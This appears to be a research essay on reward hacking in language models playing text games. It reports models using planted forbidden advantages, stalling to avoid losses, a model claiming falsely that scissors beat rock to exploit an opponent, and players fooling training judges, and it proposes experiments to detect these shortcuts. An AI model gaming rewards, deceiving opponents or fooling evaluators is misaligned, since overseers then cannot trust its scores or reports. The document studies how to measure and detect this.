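In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) make one kind of reward hacking easy to count. They built Hack-Verifiable TextArena from 21 games in TextArena, an open collection of text games, by giving the player simulated computer files that contain forbidden advantages. A program checks every action and logs a hack whenever the player uses one of these advantages, so nobody has to read the transcripts.

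A trajectory is one or more consecutive games in which the model remembers the earlier ones. The two main measures are

hack rate = P(at least one hack in a trajectory)

hack-free win rate = P(win | no hack in that game).

The researchers tested 12 models, with five trajectories of three games for each game and type of hack:

| Planted advantage | Players | Average hack rate | Range across models | Hack-free win rate |
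| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hidden solution | One | 12.7% | 0–56.3% | 61.1% |
| A bug in the game | One | 34.8% | 8–50% | 55.8% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | Two | 17.5% | 0–60% | 46.0% |
| Editing what the opponent is told | Two | 3.8% | 0–31.4% | 45.5% |

The 34.8% is the share of trajectories that contained at least one hack, and each trajectory has three games. The share of games with a hack could be as low as 11.6%, if each of those trajectories contained a hack in only one game.

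A model's rate for one type of hack is weak evidence about its rate for others. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate for exploiting bugs and the highest for editing the opponent's instructions. Without it, the average editing rate falls from 3.8% to 1.3%. The samples are also small. The two-player rates are mostly multiples of 1/35, which suggests 35 trajectories per model. A model with a true hack rate of 8% would have about a 5% chance of showing no hacks in 35 trajectories.

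Five of the models also played harder and easier versions of three puzzles. In a harder version of Wordle, for example, they had two guesses instead of six. Hack rates rose with difficulty for most models and games.

If a model cheats mostly in hard games, its win rate in the games where it didn't cheat can overstate its skill. Suppose that, without cheating, it would win 80% of 50 easy games and 20% of 50 hard ones, or half overall. If it cheats in 40 of the hard games, the remaining 60 are 50 easy games and 10 hard ones, and it wins 42 of them. Its hack-free win rate is then 70%, although its skill hasn't changed.

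Telling models to follow the rules lowered their hack rates, and explicitly forbidding hacks lowered them further, but not to zero. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked less under pressure. In two-player games, telling a model that its opponent was weak or strong also had little effect.

Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with 20 trajectories each, and once a model had hacked one game, it almost always hacked again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive" and take it as a sign that the hacks were deliberate. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that a model that has found the answer once can look in the same place again.

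A model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. In the main comparison, the instructions required models to follow the game's rules but didn't specify whether they could look through the files.

### What the log misses

In DontSayIt, one of the eight two-player games, each player has a secret word and tries to get the other to say it. The game is a draw if neither has done so after 20 turns. A player could answer "Tell me more" every time, and the log would record the game as free of hacks. Any wins would count towards the player's hack-free win rate.

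Stalling helps a player less here than in Adversarial Taboo, because a player cannot win by guessing the word. A player who stalls can only draw or wait for the opponent to make a mistake. *Breaking the Impasse* trained models on this game and found that the results of self-play became nearly uniform under earlier methods. The results would be uniform if both players stalled and every game was a draw, but also if one role always won. The paper doesn't count evasive replies.

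Roth and colleagues also tested finished models and did not train any by self-play, so their hack rates don't show what competition would reinforce. Reinforcement learning for reasoning does seem to increase hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compares four pairs of models from before and after such training. In every pair, the later model exploited badly specified tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

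### Playing with strangers

If a player's success depends on the habits of the copy it trained with, it should do worse with an unfamiliar partner or opponent. Researchers can test this by repeating the training with different random seeds and pairing players from separate runs. A large drop in performance would suggest a private code or a trick that works only on the player's own copy.

In an extreme example from *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), agents learned to signal from scratch instead of starting with a human language. Across 25 runs, partners from the same run succeeded 98% of the time, while partners from different runs succeeded 14.4% of the time. Language models share a language before they play, so they need not show such a gap. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), mixed teams of Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini played the cooperative card game Hanabi. In early results, their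 scores fell between those of teams using only Grok 3 Mini and teams using only o4-mini.

In a competitive game, a new opponent may also be stronger or weaker than the old one. *SocialGym* (2026) tested models on Werewolf, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models, but 37% against itself. The gap probably means GPT-5-mini is better than most models at catching werewolves, and is not evidence of a shortcut. A fair test compares the trained player with an untrained one against the same unfamiliar opponents.

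*Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) makes that kind of comparison for social conversations, scoring four methods with three partners: the original Qwen model, an outside Llama model, and a copy of the player itself. The paper's method, TACT, had the highest average score for achieving its goals with every partner. Losing that lead with Llama would have suggested that training had fitted it to Qwen's behavior. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), a trained agent's lead over a standard method did shrink, to 1.1 percentage points, when its partner changed from a frozen model to a copy of itself.

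Testing a player against opponents from separate training runs may be enough for some purposes. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) found that cooperative agents did as well with partners from different implementations as with partners from different seeds of the same implementation. But Taboo players that start from the same language model may all have the habit of asking for hints. Stalling also works against any attacker that gives good clues, so a stalling defender could easily pass this test.

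Playing with people is a stricter test, and Liao and colleagues' negotiators passed a version of it when their scores with people rose. Researchers should also test the model with people before training, because some models already communicate better with each other than with people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of models settled on shared ways of describing things, but pairs of one model and one person did not. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 15 people used GPT's descriptions to pick out a flag from ten. They did about as well as the average of four models, but GPT itself outscored them in all three conditions. If a model is learning a shortcut, the gap between its scores with copies of itself and its scores with people should widen during training.

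### Training an opponent to find the weakness

To look for weaknesses that both copies share, researchers can freeze the player and train a new opponent whose only aim is to beat it. If π is the frozen player, ν its opponent, u the opponent's expected payoff and v what perfect play would earn the opponent, the player's exploitability in a zero-sum game is

max over ν of u(ν, π) − v.

*Reinforcement Learning* describes a practical version of this test, which trains an opponent against the player until the opponent stops improving, then reports the opponent's success rate. This rate can understate the player's weakness, since the opponent may not learn the best reply. If the opponent soon wins by repeating one move that the player's own copies never tried, the player's earlier wins depended on a shortcut.

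Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues ran this test in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), using a game in which two players exchange messages and then divide some coins. Each player holds rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin ten times as much as the other player does. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit the larger model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock.

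They then froze a player trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes the other player's interests into account. This player had learned to punish greed and then return to cooperation. A new opponent could not exploit it and learned to cooperate. The method was not fully reliable, since two of its eight training runs ended in greedy play.

This kind of test can be easy to run for games with simple moves. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had six models play matching pennies, where a predictable player loses. An opponent fitted to half of a model's choices and tested on the rest earned 16% to 56% more than it would have against perfect play. When the models could use a randomiser, the gain fell to 14% or less.

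However, a player can be hard to exploit without being skilful. In the coin game, greedy players earned 27.5 on average against each other. Cooperative players earned 49.9 together but only 17.5 against a greedy player. The Taboo defender that gives stock replies and never guesses has an exploitability of about 0, although an exploitability test would catch a defender that stalls and then trusts the clues.

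### Judges that training never used

If the training judge's score rises while other judges' scores stay flat or fall, the player has probably learned to raise that judge's score without playing better.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) gives an example close to Taboo. The researchers trained models to write realistic replies and used a small Qwen model to score them. The models learned to write very long replies, repeat recent turns and ask unnecessary clarifying questions. These tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, which the researchers had not used in training. When the researchers tried to block the tricks with filters and a reward based on length, new ones appeared.

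A second judge may still share the first one's mistakes. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether agents had taken planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and agreed on 93.6% of runs. But each model matched the human label in only 19 of the 25 cases that a person also judged. The researchers had chosen these cases to investigate disagreements, so 76% is not a fair estimate of overall accuracy, but the mismatches show that agreement between models is weak evidence that their judgments are correct.

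Judges can also help show when learning stopped. A steady self-play score couldn't show this, so Kenton and colleagues pitted earlier and later versions of their debaters against each other. The results settled after about 40% of training, with no clear sign of cycling.

### Measuring what a reply contributes

The most direct test is to score the replies themselves. If the defender wins more often while its replies become less relevant or informative, it is probably taking a shortcut.

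Existing scores can detect some shortcuts. *CORE* (2025) measures how varied and repetitive models' language is in cooperative, competitive and neutral games. *Breaking the Impasse* uses a separate model to measure how similar a player's utterances are in meaning. Both could detect a defender that repeats one stock phrase, but not one that asks for a hint in fifty different ways. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) uses a cooperative game inspired by Taboo and tracks the length of messages and how many new words they introduce. Short, repeated messages are a success in that game because the players are supposed to develop efficient names for things, but the same scores can indicate empty language in another game.

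For Taboo, a more suitable score would measure whether a reply depends on what the attacker said. A frozen language model could compare the reply's probability after the attacker's actual message with its average probability after messages from other games:

score = log₂ [P(reply | actual message) / average P(reply | other messages)].

A request for another hint might have a probability of 0.05 both after a clue about pandas and after other messages, so it scores 0. "Is it a kind of bear?" scores 6.6 if its probability is 0.002 after the clue and 0.00002 after other messages. "Is it a spoon?" would probably score below 0, because it fits most other conversations better.

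A reply that copies the attacker's question would score well without adding anything, so researchers should ignore copied words when scoring. They should also compare the scores with human judgements, as *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) does for a different score. In that paper, people and an AI model rated how rational simulated users were in 100 conversations, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.81. The paper leaves tests with real users to future work.

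A low-information reply, such as a request for a hint, may be evasive, or the defender may be unable to infer the word. One way to tell is to pause the game before each reply and prompt a copy of the defender for its best guess, without showing that guess to either player. If the copy confidently guesses a word such as "panda" and the defender still asks for another hint, the request is probably evasive.

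### A direct experiment with Taboo

No published study appears to have combined these measurements for a defender trained on Adversarial Taboo. A suitable experiment would start from one model that already knows the format and train it in three versions, with several random seeds for each:

1. SPAG's rules, with no check on relevance.
2. The same rules, except that the defender loses if a frozen judge finds its reply irrelevant or empty.
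3. SPAG's rules with random losses, as frequent as the relevance losses in the second version.

The third version is needed because any extra risk of losing discourages long conversations, even if that risk is unrelated to relevance. All three versions should keep lost and tied games in the update, because discarding them, as SPAG does, could hide the effect.

At regular intervals, the researchers would test each defender on new words against the same frozen attackers. They would record wins, losses and ties separately, and count the wins that included an evasive reply. A judge not used in training would identify the evasive replies, and people would check a sample.

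To measure usefulness, each model would play cooperative Taboo with people, who give it clues to help it guess. The researchers would count how many words each pair solves and how many clues they need. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a version of this game to test language models, and *Playpen* (2025) includes one among seven training games and tests for improvement on eight others. Stalling gains the model nothing when its partner is cooperative, so this test would show whether the habit of stalling carries over and whether the model can still help.

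| Result | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Without the relevance rule, evasive replies and wins rise but usefulness doesn't; with the rule, usefulness rises | The shortcut displaced the intended skill |
| Evasive replies rise only without the rule, but usefulness rises equally in both versions | The shortcut did little harm outside the game |
| Evasive replies stay rare in every version | The incentive was too weak to matter in training of this length |
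| The training judge finds few evasive replies, but people find many | The defender learned to fool the judge |
| Random losses help as much as the relevance rule | The added risk mattered more than relevance |

The experiment looks manageable. In *Breaking the Impasse*, a run of 400 updates on a comparable game took about 30 hours on eight GPUs. If pairs solved 60% of words with one version and 70% with another, researchers would need about 350 human games per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing the starting model and the first two versions would take about 1,050 games, slightly fewer than Liao and colleagues collected for their negotiation study. Researchers would need more games if results varied widely between training runs with different seeds.
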